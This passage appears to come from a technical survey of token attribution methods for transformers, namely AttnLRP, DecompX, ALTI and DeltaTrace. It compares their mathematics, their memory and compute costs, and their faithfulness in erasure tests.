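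$$R_i = u_i \Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big).$$

This is ordinary gradient times input for the softmax. Finally, each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so its relevance is again split equally between the two.

Suppose the position of "cabinets" attends to "key" with a score of 1 and to "the" with a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the value from "key" is 2 and the value from "the" is 0, the output is 1.46. With frozen weights, all 1.46 goes to the value from "key". AttnLRP gives that value only 0.73 and sends the other 0.73 to the attention weight on "key". The softmax rule passes 0.20 of this to the attention score, where it is split equally between the query at "cabinets" and the key vector at "key". If "to" helped shape that query in an earlier layer, "to" can receive some credit under AttnLRP.

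The remaining 0.53 disappears, so AttnLRP's scores don't add up to the output. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax gives every token a weight of $1/N$ when all $N$ scores are zero. They treat this part of the output as a hidden bias that belongs to no token.

Earlier versions of LRP tried to keep all the relevance. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also expanded the softmax around a point but shared the constant term equally among its inputs. An attention score of zero can then receive relevance, and because the next rule divides by that score, the result becomes huge. In an example about Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues found relevances as large as $10^{15}$ with this approach, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

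AttnLRP also has a saturation problem. If we raise the score for "key" from 1 to 10 in the example above, its attention weight becomes 0.99995. The weight still receives half of the output, about 1, but the softmax rule passes on less than 0.0005, so the tokens that made the model attend to "key" get almost no credit. AttnLRP therefore gives substantial credit to the tokens that determine attention only where attention is spread across several tokens. Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP identifies the right words better than frozen weights in some model families but not in others.

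Arras and colleagues were the first to show that AttnLRP also needs only small changes to the forward pass. They leave the softmax unchanged and replace each product $ab$ with $0.5\,ab$ plus a detached copy of $0.5\,ab$. This keeps the value the same but halves the gradients. LXT's *Quickstart* documentation describes this gradient version as identical to the original AttnLRP.

The halving rule also matters outside attention. Llama-style feed-forward networks multiply two vectors that both depend on the input. BERT has no such step in its feed-forward networks, and DecompX's equations don't cover it. An attribution method can freeze one factor or give half the credit to each. A forward and a backward method will agree on such a model only if they make the same choice.

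### What still needs a forward decomposition

A backward pass starts from one number in the model and finds each token's share of it, whereas a forward decomposition finds the tokens' shares of every number. Because the frozen model is linear, we can count the backward passes needed to recover the same information.

| What we want to split among the tokens | Backward passes |
|---|---|
| One logit | 1 |
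| The difference between two logits | 1 |
| All three logits of an MNLI classifier | 3 |
| The logits of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, at one position | 768 |
| All vectors in one layer of BERT-base, for a 100-token text | 76,800 |

The fourth row lists 768 rather than 50,257 because all the logits at a position come from the same final vector, which has 768 entries. Once we know each token's share of those entries, we can multiply by the unembedding matrix to get its share of every logit.

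For an ordinary heat map of one prediction or a contrastive explanation, then, a forward decomposition adds only its way of sharing out biases. The same is true for explaining one number inside the model, such as how strongly a vector points in the "climate change" direction, because a backward pass can start from that number. LRP's scores would still differ from those of *DePass*.

The forward method is better for mapping how much each token contributes to every other token's vector in every layer, because measuring a contribution by length requires all the entries of that token's part of the vector, not just one number. It is also better for Oh and Schuler's measure, which needs each token's share of every logit.

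Some rules, such as AbsDot and the softmax rule in *DePass*, need the separate parts of the decomposition. The *DePass* rule needs them because it divides each neuron's output by comparing the tokens' contributions at that neuron. If such a rule proves more faithful than a single slope per neuron, a frozen gradient won't be able to replace it.

A backward pass also gives the relevance of every neuron it passes through. DecompX shows which tokens contributed to a neuron but not how much that neuron mattered for the final output. Achtibat and colleagues used these relevances on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold weather. They switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, which they had found relevant for predicting "sweets". The model then continued "Ice bears live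 in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The result suggests that the relevances can help find neurons with a recognisable function. It is weaker evidence that the neurons were ranked correctly, because strongly amplifying a neuron for sweets might well make the model write about sweets even if the ranking were wrong.

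## What do these methods cost in memory and time?

A forward decomposition stores a vector for every pair of tokens, so its memory grows with the square of the text's length. A backward pass avoids this when we want to explain only one output. The figures below are for BERT-base, whose vectors have $d = 768$ numbers of four bytes each. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes.

### Counting DecompX's vectors

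Between two layers, the model holds one vector for each of the $N$ tokens. DecompX splits each of these into $N$ parts, so it holds $N \times N$ vectors. With 512 tokens, the longest text BERT accepts, this gives

$$\text{model: } 512 \times 768 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 1.6 \text{ MB},$$
$$\text{DecompX: } 512 \times 512 \times 768 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 0.8 \text{ GB}.$$

The middle layer of the feed-forward network is four times as wide, with 3,072 numbers per vector, so the parts there take up 3.2 GB. For a model of the same width that reads 4,096 tokens, the sums are

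$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \times 768 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 52 \text{ GB},$$
$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \times 3{,}072 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 206 \text{ GB}.$$

Eight times as many tokens need 64 times as much memory.

For the arithmetic, it is easiest to count multiply-adds, the multiplications and additions that make up a matrix product. Multiplying a vector of length $d$ by a $d \times d$ matrix takes $d^2$ of them. One layer needs:

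| Step | Plain forward pass | DecompX |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | $2Nd^2$ | none |
| Attention scores | $N^2d$ | none |
| Value and output matrices | $2Nd^2$ | $2N^2d^2$ |
| Weighted sum over positions | $N^2d$ | $N^3d$ |
| Feed-forward network | $8Nd^2$ | $8N^2d^2$ |
| Total | $12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$ | $10N^2d^2 + N^3d$ |

DecompX skips the first two steps because it reuses the attention weights from an ordinary forward pass. Dividing one total by the other gives

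$$\frac{10N^2d^2 + N^3d}{12Nd^2 + 2N^2d} = N \cdot \frac{10d + N}{12d + 2N}.$$

For 512 tokens, a plain pass through one layer takes 4 billion multiply-adds, and DecompX takes another 1.65 trillion, about 410 times as many (512 × 8,192 / 10,240). This count leaves out small operations such as adding biases, and it slightly overstates the work in the first layer, where most of the incoming parts are still zero.

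| Tokens | Parts between layers | Parts inside the feed-forward network | Added arithmetic, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.9 MB | 7.7 MB | 21 |
| 150 | 69 MB | 276 MB | 123 |
| 512 | 0.8 GB | 3.2 GB | 410 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 GB | 12.9 GB | 791 |
| 4,096 | 52 GB | 206 GB | 2,771 |

DecompX therefore needs little memory for an average SST-2 sentence, which has about 25 tokens. But programs usually pad every text in a batch to the length of the longest, so one 512-token text among 31 short ones raises the total memory held between layers to 26 GB.

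DecompX needs nearly as much arithmetic as occlusion, which needs one forward pass per token. On a 512-token text, occlusion would take 513 forward passes and DecompX the equivalent of about 411. Modarressi and colleagues nevertheless left perturbation methods such as occlusion out of their comparison, partly because of those methods' documented inefficiency. DecompX produces more information from this computation because it also splits every vector inside the model. It can also run the work in large parallel blocks, but this requires the memory described above.

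Modarressi and colleagues ran their experiments on an RTX A6000 graphics card and wrote that limited resources kept them from testing GPT-2 and T5. Memory alone can't explain the omission of the smallest GPT-2, which has the same width and number of layers as BERT-base. In a text generator, each position uses only information from itself and earlier positions, so about half of the $N \times N$ parts are always zero and an implementation could leave them out.

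### ALTI and the alternatives

ALTI also forms $N \times N$ vectors inside a layer, which take 0.8 GB for 512 tokens. After scoring them, it keeps only a 512 × 512 table of scores, which takes 1 MB per layer. At 4,096 tokens, the vectors take 52 GB and the table takes 67 MB.

The amount of arithmetic ALTI needs depends on the order of its steps. A program can multiply each token's value vectors by the output matrices once, before forming any pairs, which takes $Nd^2$ multiply-adds. Adding up the $H$ heads for every pair takes another $HN^2d$. With BERT-base's 12 heads and 512 tokens, these two steps take about two thirds as much arithmetic as a plain forward pass, and normalisation and distances add a smaller amount. If the program forms the pairs first and then multiplies each one by the output matrix, that multiplication alone takes as much arithmetic as about 38 forward passes.

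A program can also waste memory by creating a full-width vector for every token pair and every head before summing over the heads. This takes 12 times as much memory as storing only the sums, or 9.7 GB for 512 tokens.

Multiplying the score tables across layers takes little compute at this length. When only one row is needed, such as the row for the classification token, the program can multiply just that row through the tables from the last layer to the first, which takes $N^2$ multiply-adds per layer instead of $N^3$.

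According to Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit takes two forward passes, while LRP and gradient times input each take a forward and a backward pass. They describe the methods' computing requirements as conceptually similar but warn that implementations can differ in time and memory. Memory use can differ greatly because ALTI-Logit's second pass builds ALTI's pairs of vectors in every layer, which an ordinary forward pass does not.

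A backward pass needs stored values from every layer of the forward pass. For each token, a BERT layer produces the equivalent of roughly 16 vectors of width $d$, half of them inside the feed-forward network. This comes to 25 MB per layer for 512 tokens. The attention weights add 12.6 MB per layer, so twelve layers need about 0.5 GB. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the input takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

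| Method | Passes for one output | Extra memory, in general | For 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 1 forward, plus scoring worth about 0.7 | $N \times N$ vectors in one layer, then $N \times N$ scores | 0.8 GB, then 1 MB per layer |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | As for ALTI | 0.8 GB, then 1 MB per layer |
| DecompX | 1 forward, plus work worth about 410 | $N \times N$ vectors in every layer | 0.8 GB, and 3.2 GB in the feed-forward network |
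| LRP, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Values from all layers | About 0.5 GB |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 16 forward, 16 backward | Values from all layers | About 0.5 GB, one step at a time |
| Occlusion | 513 forward | Values from one layer | Under 0.05 GB, one token at a time |

DecompX thus takes about 200 times as much arithmetic as LRP to produce a heat map of one prediction. The gap narrows when we explain many outputs.

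### Trading memory for time

ALTI doesn't have to hold the vectors for all its pairs in memory at once. The scores for one position depend only on the parts of that position's vector, so a program can compute one row of the table, discard the vectors and move on to the next. This cuts memory use from 0.8 GB to 1.6 MB without adding any arithmetic. It also leaves the GPU less work to do in parallel, so processing several rows at a time is a better compromise than processing one.

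DecompX can also process normalisation and the feed-forward network row by row, which reduces the 3.2 GB to about 6 MB. But attention in the next layer uses the parts at every position, so the program must keep all 0.8 GB between layers and needs another 0.8 GB while it writes the new parts.

A program can use less memory than that by following one source token at a time. *DePass* points out that each component of a decomposition can pass through the next layer independently. In "the key to the cabinets", we could carry the parts that come from "key" through all twelve layers, record the score, and start again with "cabinets". The program then holds only one vector per position at any moment, the same as the model.

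Processing the source tokens in batches doesn't change the total arithmetic. For a 512-token text, each of the 512 source tokens still takes about four fifths of the arithmetic of a forward pass. The program also has to save the attention weights and activation slopes, which take about 0.23 GB, or recompute them for each batch. With 32 source tokens per batch, the parts take 50 MB between layers and 201 MB in the feed-forward network.

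DecompX can process source tokens a few at a time in a single pass only without bias sharing. The denominator of its AbsDot rule sums dot products over all source tokens, so a program can't compute any token's share of the bias until it has processed them all. With bias sharing, it needs one pass to compute the denominators and another to assign the shares.

A single extra pass through the model isn't enough, because the way one bias is divided among the parts changes the parts that reach the next bias. DecompX's equations have five such biases per layer, or 60 in BERT-base's encoder. Restarting from the first layer for each one would multiply the arithmetic by about 30. A more sensible program would pause at every bias, move the parts to main memory, and bring them back block by block, but data transfer could then become the bottleneck. The softmax rule in *DePass* causes the same problem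 at every neuron.

Tracking the biases separately, as an extra token, avoids the problem. A 512-token text then has 513 sources, which increases memory and time by only about 0.2%.

Other savings reduce the arithmetic too:

- **The last layer needs only one position.** A classifier reads the final vector of the classification token, so DecompX needs $N$ parts there, not $N \times N$. This removes nearly all the work of one layer in twelve, or about 8% of the total. It doesn't lower the peak memory of the earlier layers, and it gives up the split of the other final vectors.
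- **The two feed-forward matrices can merge.** With frozen slopes, $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta)\,W_1$ is a single $d \times d$ matrix for each position. Building it takes $4d^3$ multiply-adds, but each part then costs $d^2$ instead of $8d^2$. This pays off above about 440 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it cuts the feed-forward arithmetic by a factor of 4.6, and the wide parts disappear. The bias inside the network would need separate treatment. The DecompX settings file, *decompx utils*, lists a fast mode for the feed-forward network, off by default, which may use this shortcut.
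- **Tokens can share a part.** If 512 tokens form 20 sentences, carrying one part per sentence takes 31 MB between layers and about 16 forward passes. The price is that we no longer see which words mattered.

Storing the parts as 16-bit numbers halves every memory figure but can cause rounding errors where large parts cancel. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.5 apart. Parts of 100.4 and −100 should add up to 0.4, but rounding turns 100.4 into 100.5, so they add up to 0.5. Arras and colleagues found that precision had almost no effect on their results for ALTI-Logit, LRP and gradients. They didn't test DecompX, whose parts may cancel more often because it keeps signed vectors through the whole model.

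### What training adds

To analyse a finished model, a program can discard one layer's parts as soon as it has computed the next layer's. Training on an explanation loss is harder. The loss compares the attributions with a target, and to reduce it the optimiser has to differentiate through every step that produced the attributions. It therefore needs the intermediate parts from all layers:

$$12 \times (0.8 + 3.2) \text{ GB} \approx 48 \text{ GB}$$

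for one 512-token text, counting only the parts between layers and one copy inside each feed-forward network. A real program would also keep the parts after the activation function and need space for gradients.

The usual remedy is to save only the parts between layers, about 10 GB in total, and recompute the rest during the backward pass. A program could also save memory by handling one source token at a time. It would first compute all the scores to find how the loss depends on each one, then repeat the calculation token by token and add up the gradients. Without bias sharing, each token would need only about 94 MB for the same two sets of parts.

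For a 512-token text, training through DecompX still takes roughly 400 to 550 times as much compute as ordinary training. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one for the prediction and two for the gradients. Differentiating through DecompX has the same pattern, so a step takes roughly 3 × 410, or 1,230 forward passes, plus another 410 if the program recomputes the parts.

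Short texts need less memory. For the longest SST-2 sentences, which have about 65 tokens, the same two sets of parts take 0.8 GB per sentence for all layers, or 25 GB for a batch of 32. This would probably fit on a large GPU, but each training step would take around 50 times as long as an ordinary one, so DecompX's main obstacle would be time. Ferreira and colleagues, who trained on SST-2 with batches of 32, used only top-layer attention, rollout and gradient times input to guide training, because these were efficient enough in memory and time.

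ALTI would be far easier to train on than DecompX. For a 512-token text, storing one vector per pair of tokens in every layer takes about 10 GB in total, and recomputing the vectors row by row reduces this to very little. Training on ALTI would add about two thirds of the arithmetic of an ordinary training step, or slightly more with recomputation.

Training on LRP explanations requires differentiating through LRP's own backward pass, which roughly doubles the compute for a training step. The `detach()` trick makes attention weights and activation slopes constants in the explanation, so gradients from the explanation loss can't flow through them. The loss could change what a token's value vector contains, but not where the model attends. To avoid this, the training code would have to write out the backward steps as ordinary operations, without detaching the attention weights and slopes.

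### Measured limits and timings

The clearest practical limit comes from Ferreira and colleagues, who found that ALTI and DecompX either ran out of memory or took prohibitively long on a set of film reviews, even with two reviews per batch on a single A100 (a data-centre GPU). The reviews averaged 786 tokens, and the longest were cut off at 1,024. The group therefore left both methods out of that analysis. For a second test set, it sampled 50 Yelp reviews and excluded any above 150 tokens so that both methods could run.

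DecompX's failure is unsurprising given the arithmetic above. Two 1,024-token reviews need 26 GB for one copy of the parts inside the feed-forward network. Keeping the parts from both before and after the activation function takes 52 GB, more than the smaller A100's 40 GB. ALTI's failure is more surprising, since its pairs should take only 6.4 GB for two reviews. But if the program kept the 12 heads separate, it would need 77 GB. In that case, the implementation would be the cause, and processing a few rows at a time could fix it.

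Implementation also affects the speed of LRP. Arras and colleagues timed AttnLRP on 1,000 sentences with two kinds of GPU, using their toolbox LRPx and a February 2025 version of LXT that did not yet work through gradients. LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT now has a gradient version of its own, so this gap may have closed.

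For larger models, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the average time per film review on a 48 GB GPU:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, seconds | Mistral-7B, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
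| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Gradient times input takes about twice as long as reading attention, as we would expect if a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass. Integrated gradients takes about ten times as long as gradient times input, rather than 16 times, probably because the program ran eight steps at once. ReAGent repeatedly replaces tokens with the help of a second language model. Huang and Chan reduced its settings to make it feasible, and it would have taken even longer otherwise. Value Zeroing sets tokens' value vectors to zero and measures how other vectors change, which takes many forward passes.

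Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients. On Llama, it takes only 0.01 seconds longer than attention, which is odd because it also needs gradients. The other methods ran through Inseq, a general library, so some of the differences may come from software overhead.

### DeltaTrace: working in tiles

A backward pass can run into memory limits too. For a model of BERT-base's size processing 4,096 tokens, the attention weights of all layers would take 9.7 GB. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing them. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass, and its extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically.

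DeltaTrace computes the log probability of a fixed response twice, first with the original prompt and then with an end-of-sequence token in place of every prompt token we want to explain. It then divides the change in log probability among the replaced tokens.

At an activation function, DeltaTrace uses the slope of the line between the two runs' values. DecompX uses the line through the origin, which is the special case where the second run's input to the neuron is zero. For example, if a GELU neuron's input is 1 in the original run, DecompX's slope is 0.84. If the input is −1 in the second run, the output rises from −0.16 in that run to 0.84 in the original, so DeltaTrace's slope is 1.00/2, or 0.5.

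DeltaTrace doesn't freeze attention weights, so unlike DecompX, it can credit tokens for directing attention. If both the weights and the value vectors change between the runs, it splits their joint effect equally, much as AttnLRP splits a product. Unlike AttnLRP's scores, DeltaTrace's add up to the change they explain.

To save memory, the program divides the table of attention weights into small tiles. It reconstructs the weights in one tile, adds that tile's effect to the gradients, and reuses the space for the next. The softmax rule needs an average over each whole row, so a first sweep collects the averages and later sweeps use them. AbsDot's denominators cause the same complication, but the softmax averages depend only on the current layer and what the layer above passes down, so the program never has to start again. It also recomputes the other intermediate values one layer at a time.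 The amount of arithmetic in attention still grows with the square of the input length.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, another recent method for long responses, on 16 examples with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total, or about 0.7 seconds per example, and FlashTrace took 12.16 seconds. Peak memory, including the model's weights, was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. If the weights were 16-bit numbers, they took up about 16 GB, so DeltaTrace needed another 2 to 3 GB.

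DeltaTrace's low memory and time use doesn't seem to make it less faithful. In an erasure test that masked prompt tokens in order of attribution, it had the best score of seven methods, including AttnLRP, on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. It did clearly worse than FlashTrace when a prompt asked for eight separate facts. The test favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its second run. Liang and colleagues didn't compare DeltaTrace with ALTI or DecompX.

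None of these comparisons gives a time in seconds for ALTI, ALTI-Logit, DecompX or LRP with frozen attention weights. For AttnLRP, Arras and colleagues report only relative speeds. A rough estimate for DecompX on an 8-billion-parameter text generator is 37 seconds for a 288-token review, close to the time for Value Zeroing. This assumes the arithmetic of about 120 forward passes at 0.31 seconds each, if the program skips the parts that are always zero. The true figure could be much lower, because a GPU handles large blocks more efficiently than single reviews and some of the 0.31 seconds is probably overhead.

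## How well do they pick out the words a classifier depends on?

The evidence for ALTI and DecompX comes mainly from erasure tests. Ferrando and colleagues ran these tests on ALTI in 2022, and Modarressi and colleagues ran them on DecompX in 2023. Each group found that its own method did best.

### Deleting words, or deleting everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined the two measures that much of the later work uses. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the $k$% of tokens with the highest attributions. For a set $K$ of percentages, the measures are

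$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \big(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big),$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \big(f(x) - f(r_k)\big),$$

where $x \setminus r_k$ is the text without the top tokens. Higher comprehensiveness is better, and lower sufficiency is better.

Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was terrible" a 0.95 probability of being negative. One attribution ranks "terrible" first and "soup" second, and another ranks "soup" first and "was" second. The table shows made-up probabilities after deleting each attribution's top one or two words, or keeping only those words.

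| Ranking | Delete one | Delete two | Comprehensiveness | Keep one | Keep two | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible", "soup" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.035 |
| "soup", "was" | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The first ranking does far better on both measures, whatever a human would think of it.

Averaging over several percentages avoids having to choose one. DeYoung and colleagues also tried deleting as many tokens as human annotators had marked on average in each dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this is difficult without human annotations and makes scores incomparable across datasets.

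Such averages are called AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve". DeYoung and colleagues use the term for both measures. Modarressi and colleagues use it for the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking tokens, which is similar to comprehensiveness when they mask the most important tokens first.

### ALTI against gradients

Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half of the tokens from texts in their three review datasets and subject-verb agreement task. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for BERT.

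| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Gradient length | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

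ALTI also led on SST-2 with RoBERTa (0.269 to 0.223 for integrated gradients) and DistilBERT (0.332 to 0.295). Ferrando and colleagues report that, on average, ALTI's comprehensiveness was 58% better than integrated gradients' and its sufficiency 38% better. The only tie was on Yelp, where another version of integrated gradients matched ALTI's sufficiency.

According to the paper, ALTI stands out on longer texts. This is true on Yelp, even if we use the lower figure of 0.221 given elsewhere in the paper. But ALTI's relative lead over integrated gradients was about the same on IMDB's long reviews (44%) as on SST-2's short sentences (42%), so length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

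Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether attributions stay the same across their ten SST-2 models, which differ only in random seed. For every pair of models, they measured the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. ALTI's attributions agreed more closely across models than those of the gradient methods.

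Agreement across seeds is useful for someone who wants stable heat maps, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. The test is based on the idea that models that behave identically should have identical explanations. The ten models are not quite identical, and two models can reach the same answer by relying on different words, in which case a faithful method would give them different attributions. An unfaithful method could also get a perfect score, for example by always marking the first quarter of the text.

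### DecompX against ALTI

Modarressi and colleagues used BERT classifiers for SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). They replaced tokens with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them, and averaged the results over a range of percentages of tokens masked. Each cell below gives the AOPC for masking the most important tokens (higher is better), then for masking the least important (lower is better).

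| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 / 0.111 | 0.498 / 0.205 | 0.342 / 0.151 | 0.401 / 0.204 |
| ALTI | 0.416 / 0.040 | 0.515 / 0.191 | 0.355 / 0.121 | 0.469 / 0.135 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 / 0.088 | 0.544 / 0.164 | 0.366 / 0.125 | 0.433 / 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 / 0.062 | 0.579 / 0.203 | 0.381 / 0.127 | 0.445 / 0.156 |
| DecompX | 0.627 / −0.001 | 0.703 / 0.104 | 0.453 / 0.085 | 0.612 / 0.035 |

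DecompX outperformed the other methods in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. On SST-2, keeping only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2.64% from 92.89%. The drop was 7.34% with the best other decomposition method and 15.6% with the best gradient method.

ALTI did less well here than in its own paper. On MNLI and QNLI, integrated gradients and even gradient times input beat it when the most important tokens were masked. But ALTI beat integrated gradients on all four datasets when the least important tokens were masked. ALTI's lead therefore depends on the task and on whether the most or least important tokens are masked.

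MNLI and QNLI both use pairs of texts, which Ferrando and colleagues had not tested. MNLI also has three classes, and ALTI gives the same scores for all of them. In one MNLI example, Modarressi and colleagues found that ALTI and GlobEnc highlighted "or bolted", although those words mattered for "contradiction" and the model had predicted "entailment". A gradient starts from one class's output, so it could avoid this mistake. ALTI's lack of class-specific scores might help explain its weaker results on MNLI, but it's at best part of the explanation, because QNLI has only two classes.

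The numbers in the two tables can't be compared directly. ALTI with BERT on SST-2 scores 0.317 in one and 0.416 in the other because the groups removed tokens differently and averaged over different percentages. Ferrando and colleagues' average also includes a step with no tokens deleted, where comprehensiveness is always zero.

### How much of DecompX's lead comes from signs?

DecompX's signed scores help a great deal in an erasure test. In the negative review "great food, terrible service", unsigned scores may lead us to mask both "terrible" and "great". That removes evidence for both sides, so the prediction may hardly change. With DecompX's scores, we would mask "terrible" first and leave "great" in place, which pushes the model towards a positive prediction.

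The SST-2 results fit this explanation. After masking by DecompX's ranking, the classifier's average accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 57.7% for ALTI and 64.5% for integrated gradients. Accuracy below 50% on a task with two roughly balanced classes suggests that the remaining words often favoured the wrong class. Masking the tokens that DecompX ranked lowest slightly raised the predicted class's probability on average, as we would expect if some of those tokens opposed the prediction.

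Signed scores give DecompX a real advantage over ALTI, but the comparison with gradients is less fair. Gradient times input and integrated gradients normally have signs too, but Modarressi and colleagues removed them by scoring each token by the length of its vector instead of summing its entries. Ferrando and colleagues also removed the signs, using lengths or averages of absolute values. The signed versions could do better on these tests, so neither paper shows how much better DecompX or ALTI would do against them, if at all.

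An ablation in the DecompX paper also suggests that keeping full vectors isn't enough to pick out the words a classifier depends on. Without the classification head, which gives the attributions their signs, DecompX's AOPC on SST-2 falls from 0.627 to 0.288, below both ALTI and integrated gradients.

### An independent re-test

Ferreira and colleagues later ran their own erasure test on SST-2 with BigBird-RoBERTa, which can read longer texts than BERT. They compared top-layer attention, rollout, gradient times input, ALTI, and two versions of DecompX, with and without the classification head.

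They normalised the scores to account for how far the prediction can move. If deleting the whole text lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the largest relevant drop is 0.4. A drop of 0.3 after deleting the top 20% of tokens would score 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

ALTI and both versions of DecompX did best, which Ferreira and colleagues say corroborates the original papers. Their result matters because they had no method of their own in the comparison. But they tested just one more model, on a dataset both original papers had already used, and left out integrated gradients, the strongest rival in those papers. The version of DecompX without a head did well here but poorly with BERT in the DecompX ablation, so how much the head matters may depend on the model.

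### Text the model never learned to read

Deleting "terrible" leaves the fragment "The soup was". If the classifier becomes less confident, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing word or the incomplete sentence. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) argues that erasure often produces inputs outside the model's training distribution, so the measurements can be inaccurate.

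Modarressi and colleagues used mask tokens to reduce this problem, because BERT saw them in pretraining. This probably helps when they mask one or two words. But BERT's pretraining selects only about 15% of tokens for prediction, so a text with half its words masked is unusual for it. The classifier's later training on reviews normally contains no masks.

One defence of erasure is that every method is tested on inputs with the same kind of damage. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison that found comprehensiveness and sufficiency were better than other measures at ranking faithful explanations above random ones. If odd inputs only added noise, a large lead such as DecompX's on SST-2 would remain. But they could also favour some methods systematically. For example, one method might tend to select scattered words, which leaves more broken sentences than selecting whole phrases.

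Retraining is another way around the problem. Modarressi and colleagues trained a new BERT model on only the tokens each method ranked highest, so the shortened texts were no longer unfamiliar to it. With the top 20% of tokens on SST-2, the new model scored 92.20 with DecompX, 88.30 with ALTI and 64.56 with integrated gradients. With the top 40% on MNLI, DecompX scored highest, at 80.95, and gradient times input (76.05) again beat ALTI (74.24).

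This shows that the selected tokens carry enough information for some model to predict the label, but the new model may use them differently from the original. Signed scores can also make the task artificially easy. In a mixed review that the original classifier called negative, DecompX would keep "terrible" and drop "great", so the selection reveals the original prediction.

### Tests that resemble the method

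LIME learns its scores from altered copies of a text, so the scores are good at predicting what happens when words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME had better comprehensiveness than simple gradients, attention and random scores on six of seven datasets. On e-SNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate, LIME scored 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients and 0.105 for attention. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Zaman and Belinkov also found that erasure tests favour methods that perturb the input, and attributed this to noise from the unfamiliar texts.

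This bias doesn't obviously explain the success of ALTI or DecompX, because neither method perturbs the text. If anything, it would have helped LIME and SHAP, which neither paper included. The results therefore show only that DecompX beat gradients and earlier decomposition methods.

It can be appropriate for a test to resemble the method it evaluates. Someone who wants to know how a classifier would react if certain words were missing should prefer a method that predicts this. The resemblance becomes a problem when we treat the test result as evidence about how the model processed the complete text.

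ALTI and DecompX freeze the attention weights, while an ordinary erasure test lets the model recompute them after tokens are removed. Huang and Chan propose running both a "dynamic-routing" test, which lets attention change, and a "fixed-routing" test, which keeps the attention weights from the original text. The fixed-routing test would match ALTI and DecompX more closely because it mostly measures the loss of what the removed tokens contributed. Huang and Chan didn't test ALTI or DecompX. But both methods did well even when attention could change, so freezing the weights can't have made their rankings useless on these classifiers.

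### Who chose the settings?

The groups that introduced ALTI and DecompX also chose the settings for the methods they compared against. For integrated gradients, Ferrando and colleagues (ALTI) averaged 100 gradients along a path from mask vectors to the actual words, while Modarressi and colleagues (DecompX) used a step size of 0.1, or about ten gradients. More steps usually make the average more accurate, so the DecompX group's version may have been weaker than it needed to be, but it still beat ALTI on MNLI and QNLI.

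The choice of baseline also matters. Ferrando and colleagues computed integrated gradients relative to mask tokens but deleted tokens in the test. Integrated gradients might have scored better with a baseline that matched the test, as DeltaTrace's replacement token matches its own test.

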